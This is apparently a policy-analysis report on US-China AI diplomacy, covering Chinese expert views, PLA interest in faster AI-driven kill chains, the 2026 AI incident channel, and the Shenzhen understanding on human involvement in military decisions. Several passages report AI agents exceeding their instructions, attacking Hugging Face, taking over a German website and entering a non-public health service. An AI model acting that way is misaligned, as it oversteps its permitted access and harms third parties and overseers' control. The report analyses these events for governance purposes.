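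Xiao, at the Tsinghua center, accepts that the two governments distrust each other and blames both for contradictory policies. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions. Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published an agenda, so Washington has proposed many of the topics. On this view, China can best avoid one-sided guardrails by bringing its own proposals.

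Xiao suggests several measures, including protected categories of critical infrastructure, voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither side should carry out, and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao also wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. The November chip rule came in the month when the next session was due, which probably weakened this argument in Beijing.

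Sun responds by calling the two countries "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. That might improve the tone of the talks, but it wouldn't settle which country loses more from a particular rule. Xiao's proposals are more useful because each would bind both sides, and a sceptic could examine its drawbacks.

### What analysts say about speed

Ding and Jiang explain how speed could make human control meaningless even with a human in charge. They cite a US military-backed project at Carnegie Mellon University that used AI and other tools to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander under stress, with more data than anyone could read, would be tempted to leave part of the judgement to the machine. As people get used to the machine, they stop checking its output and assume the old safety procedures still apply. Operators of Lavender, an AI targeting system that Israel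 used in Gaza, reportedly said they did little except approve its choices.

A nuclear warning system would also have little real data to learn from, and an enemy could feed it false radar signals. Ding and Jiang add that American developers may build in the assumption that China is hostile, which would make the system more likely to recommend an attack. They offer no evidence that this has happened.

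A false alarm could also begin outside the armed forces. Dong Ting, another fellow at the Tsinghua center, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". For example, a fake video of an American warship ramming a Chinese fishing boat could cause public anger and a diplomatic protest within hours, while experts might need days to examine it. Dong proposes that the two governments consult for a few hours through their existing crisis channels before they respond politically.

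Chinese officers, by contrast, have shown a strong interest in using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) report this in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals with links to the PLA, along with officers' statements and press articles. *PLA Daily* alone carried one or two articles a month on this use of AI.

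| Author | Position | What speed is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng Haiqing | Major general, Henan Provincial Military District | Completing the cycle of observation, decision and action sooner, and "instant kills" |
| Gao and Chen | Air defence brigade, Eastern Theater Command | Software that matches targets with weapons in real time and completes the kill chain by itself |
| Zhou Xiaoli | National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university | Networks that quickly concentrate and release combat power |
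| Tang Xueqin and colleagues | Engineering University of the Joint Logistics Support Force | Faster supply, because slow logistics would hold back rapid strikes |

Gao and Chen's proposal is hard to reconcile with *PLA Daily*'s assurance that commanders keep the final say. Headquarters would issue a list of targets, and the software would choose the weapons and assign the strikes. A commander could approve the list in advance, but might have no chance to reconsider a target once the system was running.

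Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wants China to do more than catch up with the United States. She wants AI to help create a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Interest in speed continued after the period RAND studied. In January 2026, an article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called for faster and more adaptable command, according to a summary by Chinascope, a translation site.

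In a RAND paper, Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or loss of control in the military texts. The officers and researchers did worry about scarce data, commanders who don't understand AI, and hidden backdoors. Those are mostly reasons why a system might fail in battle, and solving them all would not rule out an accidental war. Wang and colleagues consider this inattention to escalation and loss of control a possible blind spot and a subject for talks with the United States.

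They may be inferring too much from what the articles leave out. Many are engineering papers on topics such as radar signals or drone formations, and an American paper on drone formations probably wouldn't discuss nuclear escalation either. The articles by serving officers are stronger evidence, because the officers chose to write about how to fight and presented speed almost entirely as an advantage.

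### How far to trust these texts

The civilian authors name many American systems they consider dangerous but discuss Chinese ones mostly in general terms or as responses to the United States. Chinese scholars can't freely criticise the PLA, so this is little evidence of whether they think Chinese systems are safe. Xiao does complain that Beijing has no public agenda, so mild criticism of the government is possible, at least on diplomacy.

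What analysts write probably also depends on the intended reader. The essays by Xiao, Qi and Sun are in English and stress cooperation, while Ding and Jiang wrote in Chinese and put building up China's forces first. These writers also have different interests, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone is hiding a harder view from foreigners. *Drawing the Line* is also in English, yet it lists both countries' military programmes fairly bluntly.

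None of these authors works at the China Institute of International Studies, which belongs to the foreign ministry, or at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Analysts at those two institutes are closer to the officials who prepare negotiating positions, and they may weigh the same arguments differently.

The military sources are the hardest to judge. Foreigners have limited access to PLA journals, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that published articles may not match what units do. Their review ends in July 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and the war with Iran. It is good evidence that Chinese officers wanted speed before the latest American push, but it doesn't cover how they explain that push or whether the war has made them more worried about losing control.

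## The return of official talks in 2026 and the AI incident channel

The US and Chinese governments resumed official talks while Chinese analysts were debating the value of such talks. Both governments were worried by how good AI models had become at hacking, and both presidents wanted results from a series of summits. So far the two sides have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but they have worked out almost none of the details of how the channel would operate.

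### Why the talks resumed

The worry about hacking grew from April 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became known. A model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself could let a small criminal group attempt attacks that used to require an intelligence service, and banks in Shanghai and Chicago may well run the same software. American officials also feared that a future Chinese model would match Mythos in cyberattacks, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. Chinese firms had already announced products that they described as Mythos-like.

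Those sources described Washington in September, so they are only indirect evidence of why the presidents agreed to talk in May. Bessent's remarks around the Beijing summit are better evidence. *落實元首共識 中國外交部* (2026), a report in the North American Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, quotes him in translation as speaking of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep the most advanced models out of the hands of non-state actors. He did not name Mythos there. But a treasury secretary, whose department worries about bank security, would have had little reason to raise the subject if the models could do no real damage.

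China announced the dialogue without mentioning any of this. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch government talks on AI and said the two countries should make AI serve "the progress of human civilization", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. South China Morning Post (2026) described the plan as a formal dialogue on improving the governance of AI. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry. After the Beijing summit, Bessent had a subject for the talks, but neither government had named a date.

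Two incidents then changed the purpose of the talks. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters reported that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In May, Bessent had talked about criminals getting hold of a strong model, but these agents belonged to a leading American company that did not intend to attack anyone, so a protocol on access to models would not have stopped them. With a warning system, other governments might at least have learned what was happening. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

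Summit diplomacy also contributed to the return of talks. Chen reported that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and treated them as a major result for the leaders' summit in Washington. This fits the earlier explanation of the Geneva talks, that Beijing values a dialogue on AI largely because it supports the overall relationship. The hacking scare probably explains the subject of the new talks better than their timing, since models were improving all year but the delegations met four days before Xi saw Trump.

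### The meeting in New York

American officials went into the preparations wanting to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI systems. They suggested that American and Chinese AI labs should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also wanted to complain about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger and more expensive one. In June, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build its own K3.

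These requests are hard to reconcile, because Moonshot would presumably be one of the labs that Washington wanted to share information, and it would be sharing it with companies that accuse it of theft. On the Chinese side, a blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits on advanced AI must apply equally to Chinese and American models.

Craig Mundie, who co-chairs one of the unofficial dialogues, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. This is a change from 2024, when there was no public sign that his group had influenced the official talks. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said that people from both countries had also discussed guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August.

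Two weeks before the meeting, it was still unclear who would speak for China. One of Chen's sources named He Lifeng as the likely choice but said Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's seven-man Politburo Standing Committee who coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips. Ding would have brought more authority over AI, but Beijing picked He Lifeng, who was already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks.

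The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. They were part of a round of trade talks, although Chen's sources had expected a meeting about AI alone. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and covers AI in a single sentence at the end. It doesn't mention Kratsios or China's science minister, Yin Hejun, both of whom had been possible participants. It's therefore unclear whether anyone with technical knowledge of AI spoke, or how long the two sides discussed AI.

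Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He wanted to start on protocols so that both sides would share a view of the main risks, which he saw as runaway agents and non-state actors. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he had in mind the spread of biological weapons capabilities as well.

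He also blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management ("not a swarm of agents", in the newspaper's Chinese version) and said AI labs could slow their work whenever they liked. Treating companies as responsible for their agents could help an incident channel, because Washington could then report an accident to Beijing without admitting that the American government did anything wrong.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

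Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the 25th, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry published its own eight-point list the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the points on AI in English.

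| Point | American text | Chinese text (English version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
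| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| The term SI | The leaders agreed to use it | Not in the eight points |

Apart from the name, the US and Chinese texts nearly match, which is unusual. The Chinese readouts after San Francisco and Lima left out the risks of AI, but this time Beijing mentioned them. Both governments also announced the incident channel, so the evidence for it is stronger than for anything only one side has reported. But the lines on AI in both texts are very short, and none mentions weapons, armed forces or human control.

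Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording, but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. For Trump, SI is just a better name for AI, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The difference could still matter later, because Bessent has spoken of incidents involving a country's "SI models", which sounds like chatbots and agents from the leading labs. If a simple image-recognition program on an American drone mistook a Chinese patrol boat for a hostile one, a US official could argue that this was not an SI incident, although the Chinese term would clearly cover it.

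The leaders also brought different attitudes to the summit. Beforehand, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi called for AI that is "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The published points, including China's, did not contain Xi's phrase.

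On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the new arrangement seemed closer to the American idea of talking only about safety and warnings than to the broad approach China had long wanted, which included ethical guidelines, procedures and human control. Guo did not dispute this. ET Net's *中國外交部* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong financial news agency, records that he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and added that China was also willing to talk to Washington. Beijing seems to have accepted a narrower arrangement than it wanted because the alternative was to have none.

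### Whether the November exchange took place

There is no public evidence that officials held the exchange due in November. Whether it took place is hard to establish partly because sources disagreed about what the exchange was. Bessent had described a meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen, while The Korea Times took the White House's phrase to mean the summit itself. On 17 November, the day before leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a separate date. 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. It gave no source for the date but described several rounds of contact, in person and online, over the agenda and participants.

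The exchange happened on 19 November, if a conversation between presidents counts. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding the next day. But presidents don't settle operational details, such as who answers a warning at night, and the September texts had promised a dialogue between governments that would cover risks and benefits.

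The officials may have met quietly or postponed. Postponement looks a little more likely, because China has been quick to publicise comparable meetings. The Board of Trade, another body that came out of the 2026 summits, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Xinhua had reported the AI session in New York within a day. Beijing would normally have said something about a session on 27 November by early December. This inference rests on the lack of an announcement, and a single official readout could overturn it.

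Expectations for the meeting were low. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she did not expect a breakthrough but that even a modest agreement could be a basis for more. Other specialists thought that exchanging information on recent incidents and safety practices would count as a success.

### What the two governments still have to decide

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

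These are very different thresholds. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the same thing happened on a Chinese health ministry's server, Washington would have to call Beijing under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many warnings about trivial break-ins that duty officers would learn to ignore them. A high threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows at the start of an incident how much harm it will do.

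Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful because governments have different incentives to report the two. A government might report its companies' accidents, and perhaps a criminal group's attack if it learned of one. It won't report its own operations, so a channel could not cover all deliberate attacks even if both governments agreed that it should.

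A government also can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then a shared threshold for telling each other. Neither has announced such a rule as part of the new arrangement. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models before release, but by early September his administration had not published the criteria. The proposal that labs police themselves also relies on voluntary cooperation. A company whose agents have broken into someone's network has legal and commercial reasons to investigate quietly before reporting it. In the German case, the agents acted in the spring and the public learned about it from journalists in September.

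China's companies already answer to a strong internet regulator, so Beijing may find it easier to demand reports, though companies that fear punishment have a reason not to report incidents. At a G20 meeting on innovation around the start of September, China also signed the Carolina Principles. In line with American policy, the principles discourage countries from writing rules specifically for AI, and a duty to report AI incidents would be such a rule. The two governments could avoid this conflict by putting the duty into ordinary cybersecurity law.

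Triolo told VOA that there "would likely need to be some technical staff dedicated to this function", either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious candidates are the Commerce Department's testing centre and the China AI Safety and Development Association, but neither was set up to receive urgent warnings around the clock. A warning sent from Beijing at 4 p.m. in winter would reach Washington at 3 a.m., so Washington would need someone on duty overnight who understands what an AI agent is and knows which senior official to call. For an incident that affects nuclear command and control or infrastructure of similar importance, Sisson wants the message to go quickly to both leaders. The person on duty would therefore need the authority to alert the White House at any hour, even with incomplete information.

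The two governments have not published a deadline for warnings either. Bessent has spoken of a direct way to notify the other side quickly and, in September, of an emergency hotline. The Chinese text mentions only a "communication channel", a term broad enough to cover an email address at a ministry. None of the experts proposes a specific number of hours. Early warnings are often wrong. An hour after an incident, a company may know little more than that an agent has left its test environment. If it waits three days, it may know everything, but the other government will have drawn its own conclusions by then. A sensible rule might require a first notice within an hour or two, containing only what the sender knows for certain, with corrections to follow. This would work only if both governments agreed not to treat an early mistake as a lie.

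Distrust does the most damage to agreement on what a warning should contain. Suppose an American agent got into a Chinese port's network through an unknown flaw in widely used software. Washington could help Beijing most by identifying the flaw so that the port's engineers could fix it. But American ports may run the same software, and Chinese intelligence could use the flaw against them before anyone fixed it. Chan suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hold back even these. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. In the port example, Washington could report when the agent got in and how to shut it out, without disclosing the model or the flaw. The Chinese engineers could then stop this agent but might not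 be able to stop another one. Peking University's Qi Haotian proposed a template along similar lines.

Neither side has said what a government must do in return when it is notified of an AI incident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War and argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack even after a warning.

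Whether either country uses the channel may depend on what the receiver of a warning agrees to do. The receiver could simply acknowledge the warning and name a contact. It could also promise to delay retaliation for some hours while the two sides check the facts, or to keep the report out of the press. The sender takes most of the risk, since a warning amounts to an admission that something of its own has gone wrong on the other's territory. If Beijing answered the first American warning with a press conference and a demand for compensation, Washington probably wouldn't send another.

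### What the Treasury's lead has gained and lost

On a Sunday, Bessent and He agreed on a dialogue and an emergency line, and both governments had announced them by the end of that week. The Geneva delegations had more technology specialists but reached no decisions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Bessent and He had direct access to the presidents and were under pressure from the approaching summit.

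Less has happened since. The remaining questions concern thresholds, staff and formats, which a close relationship with Trump does little to resolve. Bessent needs expertise from other departments, above all Commerce, which has the government's best group of model testers, but he has been at odds with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Mint reported that in November Bessent publicly faulted Commerce for leaving a company off a trade blacklist. Bessent denies any real division in the cabinet.

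The move to the Treasury did not directly remove the military side from the talks, because neither defence ministry was in Geneva either. But the National Security Council, which ran the American side there, works with the Pentagon every day and would have found it easier than the Treasury to add an officer to a delegation. In New York, the only other American whom Xinhua named was a trade negotiator. The council still takes part in China policy, so Trump could correct this with one instruction, but there is no sign that he has.

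The AI talks' closer tie to trade is more serious, though the two were never completely separate. China raised chip controls in Geneva, when diplomats and security officials were in charge. Now the same people handle both subjects. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued the chip rule that the Treasury had helped write, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent was thus responsible for tightening the chip rules in the same month that he was supposed to be building trust on AI, and his Chinese counterparts are also responsible for trade.

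Supporters of the arrangement can point out that the summit went ahead anyway, and can argue that a link to trade protects the AI talks because neither side wants to lose the tariff cuts. That may be true while the trade talks are going well, but even then AI competes for attention with easier subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that agricultural trade was much simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy to show results. The Board of Trade has met, and its working group on agriculture is about to meet. If the AI exchange has slipped, competition from easier subjects is one plausible reason.

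### A narrow exchange or agreed red lines

Most of the American specialists want the dialogue to start small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation in which each side explains what it fears from advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce the danger. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Chen that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, even if the results are limited.

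Chris McGuire's view of the rivalry explains why they don't ask for more. The United States is ahead in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. On that view, neither side wants limits, because Washington would give up its lead and Beijing its chance to close the gap. Talks would require both sides to give up much less, and McGuire thinks they could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Trump's statements in September also showed reluctance to accept new guardrails, and a dialogue that demanded them might have lost his support. In November he announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

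Supporters of red lines reply that a government can describe its fears for years without changing anything. If the two sides agreed that no AI agent may enter the other's nuclear warning networks, a government that found one there would know a rule had been broken, and the other government could not call it ordinary espionage. Without such a rule, a government that receives a warning learns what happened but has no standard for judging it. LaRoche's point about missing criteria supports this. Chinese commentary also leans towards a wider agenda. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a state-run site, calls for the dialogue to build consensus on the limits of AI's use, on keeping systems controllable, and on preventing misuse and handling emergencies, but it does not propose a specific prohibition or mention weapons.

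Supporters of the narrow exchange have good arguments against adding red lines. Neither government can check what software the other runs, and they have no common definition of human control. Red lines could also discourage reporting. If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a forbidden network, warning Beijing would also mean admitting that the United States had broken its commitment, and some officials in Washington would probably want to wait and see whether China noticed.

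The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a promptly reported accident does not count as a violation. American pilots who quickly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty under a similar arrangement. Such an arrangement would be harder between rivals, because each would suspect the other of passing off a failed operation as an accident. But both sides could check the first few reports against their own logs.

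The narrow exchange is the better place to start, mainly because both governments have already agreed to it and have not yet managed even that much in public. But it can't avoid red lines entirely, because when officials decide which incidents deserve a call, they also decide which systems the other side's AI must stay out of. Sisson's category of nuclear command and similarly critical infrastructure would need a list, or the official on duty would not know when to alert the president. Bessent has moved a little in this direction. In his speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reported. China's summary of the dialogue contains no such item. Beijing has called for human control at the United Nations since 2021, but it would have to decide whether it also wants to discuss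 the subject with the US Treasury.

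## The Shenzhen understanding on humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, nine days after Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. If he is right, they have extended the principle of the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to the armed forces in general. But the promise consists of a few spoken sentences from one American official, and they don't quite match each other.

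### What each side says about the meeting

聯合新聞網 lists Bessent among the officials who sat with Trump, along with Rubio, Lutnick and Greer. Xi's side included He Lifeng and Wang Yi. The list has no defence minister or military officer from either country. The Straits Times reported that the talks ran over into an unplanned lunch, so Bessent may have heard things that no official summary included.

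The Chinese readout came out the same afternoon. In Xinhua's full text, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence immediately follows one on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud, and it does not mention armed forces or weapons. The readout doesn't present even this general phrase as something that Trump accepted. It is part of Xi's own remarks, and the separate paragraph on what both sides agreed, including an action plan for the relationship, does not mention AI. The text describes Trump as wanting more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence".

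Xi had used the phrase in Washington two months earlier, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated it on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. In his opening remarks at a press conference on the summit that evening, as published in HK01's *APEC·片|王毅總結記者會足本重溫 談中俄美歷史性會晤、六大成果* (2026), Wang Yi mentioned AI only in connection with the region's economic work.

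No comparable American document is known. The Straits Times reported after the talks that Washington had yet to publish its own account. The closest thing to an official American text is a social media post quoting Bessent's sentence, from the White House account Rapid Response 47. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reproduces the post and adds that the White House did not answer the newspaper's questions about the agreement.

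Trump's own remarks only partly support Bessent. In September he said he expected no move towards guardrails from his summit with Xi, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation as China's Xi calls for cooperation on safety* (2026). But he told Fox News on the same trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he said that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had therefore agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

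None of these reported remarks mentions weapons. The worry about trillions of dollars is about AI companies, so Trump's guardrails may well concern commercial models and could be separate from the promise Bessent described.

No Chinese official is known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account. The embassy's statement came out a day before he spoke, so it wasn't a reply. Beijing's silence is weak evidence that the account is accurate. Beijing could have corrected Bessent within hours if he had invented a promise by Xi, but it had nothing to lose by staying silent. It had just given Trump a very warm welcome, it needs Bessent for the trade talks, and his claim makes Xi look responsible.

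The governments were able to put a security promise in writing that day. After the bilateral talks, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that all three governments published similar versions. The declaration's four points also cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum and legal immunity for state officials, but apparently not AI. AI may have been left out partly because the understanding was only between the US and China, while Russia also signed the declaration. But that doesn't explain why the understanding is missing from the Chinese readout of the bilateral meeting.

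Most likely, Xi repeated his general phrase, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the result in military terms. The subject may also have come up when the presidents discussed nuclear weapons, a part of the talks Bessent called "very robust", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In either case, Xi may have agreed to something narrower than what Bessent announced, without anyone having lied.

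### Three wordings in one interview

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes three different wordings from Bessent. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described a shared position that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

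The first wording has the broadest scope and the weakest requirement. It applies to any military decision, however small, but it refers to decisions that the AI makes and requires only that a person be "involved". An officer who watches a screen while software picks targets is involved in some sense. The Lima statement calls for human control, which is a much stronger requirement.

The second wording is stricter about the machine because it forbids autonomy, but it applies only to major actions. The third is the weakest because it requires a person at the launch of a major operation but does not specify what the software may do afterwards. The table shows how the three wordings would classify some cases either country might face.

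| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile-defence battery on automatic | Forbidden if each shot is a decision | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Drone swarm that chooses its targets | Forbidden if each target is a decision | Unclear | Allowed if an officer sent it |
| Cyberattack by an AI agent | Forbidden if no person took part | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage and the orders |

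The crew of an American destroyer off Taiwan might set its missile defences to automatic because an anti-ship missile could arrive less than a minute after it comes over the horizon. The captain decides only to switch the system on, and the software makes the remaining decisions. If each interception is a military decision, the first wording would require a person to approve every shot. No navy would accept that rule, because waiting for approval could get its ships sunk. So the first wording either requires only that a person switch the system on, or is a promise that neither side intends to keep.

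The second wording seems to fit this case better, since shooting down a missile is not usually a major action. But the crew can't always know what the software is shooting at. In April 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq misidentified a US Navy jet as a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. If a destroyer's automatic defences made the same mistake with a Chinese fighter, it would be a major event, even though the crew had treated the system as routine protection.

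The swarm case is harder. Suppose an American officer sends 200 drones against air-defence radars on the Chinese coast, and the software decides which radars to hit. An attack on the Chinese mainland is certainly major, but Washington could say that the action was the whole attack, which a human ordered, and that the choice of radars was a detail. Beijing could answer that the choice mattered most, because one of the radars also served its nuclear warning network. Nothing Bessent said would settle this argument, but the third wording would allow the attack.

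In the cyber case, a Chinese military unit might send an AI agent into the network of a power company on Guam, with orders only to map it. If the agent found a way to cut the power and used it, a human would have launched the spying but not the attack. A week-long blackout at an American naval base would break the second wording and probably the third, but a five-minute one might break neither. If the agent belonged to the Ministry of State Security rather than the PLA, Beijing could deny that any military decision had been made. This scenario is plausible, given how far OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions in July.

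The word "major" is therefore the main difficulty. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. A test based on how much damage an action did would come too late to guide the officer who switches a system on. A workable definition would have to use facts the officer can know beforehand, such as whether the system may fire on crewed ships and aircraft, on the other country's territory or on anything connected with its nuclear forces.

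Even a good definition would leave a gap, because machine-speed escalation would probably start small, as in the case of the two drones near a reef. One shot at an unmanned aircraft is hardly a major military action, and neither is a return shot. Only the first wording covers these early steps, and it is also the one the armed forces are least likely to accept in full.

### How it compares with the Lima statement

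| | Lima statement | Shenzhen understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only major military actions |
| Role of people | Control | Involvement |
| Refers to AI | No | Yes, as "SI" |
| Record | Nearly the same sentence in both readouts | One American official's interview |
| Confirmed by China | Yes | No |
| Way to check compliance | None | None |

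The Shenzhen understanding covers a broader subject than the Lima statement but is less well documented. An American diplomat can hold Beijing to its own words from Lima, but would have to cite a treasury secretary's television remarks for Shenzhen. A Chinese counterpart could reply that Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control. Other states would also struggle to build on the understanding because it has no agreed wording for a UN resolution to cite.

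The Shenzhen understanding does have one advantage, which is that Trump has about two years left in office, while Biden had only nine weeks when he met Xi in Lima. Trump and Xi command the forces that would have to carry out the promise, and they could still turn it into a written commitment and order their officers to follow it.

### Whether either country would have to change anything

The main American rule is the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon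 and the situation.

Senior officials must approve most weapons that pick their own targets, once before development and again before the weapons enter service. The directive waives this review for certain defences of crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if a person supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. This waiver covers the destroyer. The swarm could pass the review if its designers and commanders met the standard. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an American version of the agent on Guam.

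Washington could therefore keep all these systems under the third wording, and probably under the second, because an officer always gives an order at the start. A strict reading of the first would require it to rewrite the directive, extend it to cyber operations and probably give up automatic missile defence. No American official has suggested any of these changes.

Bessent's words go beyond the directive in one respect, because he spoke of decisions and the directive governs weapons. A decision-support system that ranks targets can shape a decision without being a weapon. But the first wording requires only that a person be involved, and American officers already approve the strikes that such software proposes. The promise sets no rules for how long an officer must look at a recommendation or what he must check.

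China's published position requires even less of the PLA. In a 2022 working paper for the UN-backed convention on conventional weapons, Beijing divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five basic features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, carry out their whole task without human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper appears to require all five for a weapon to count as unacceptable. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time.

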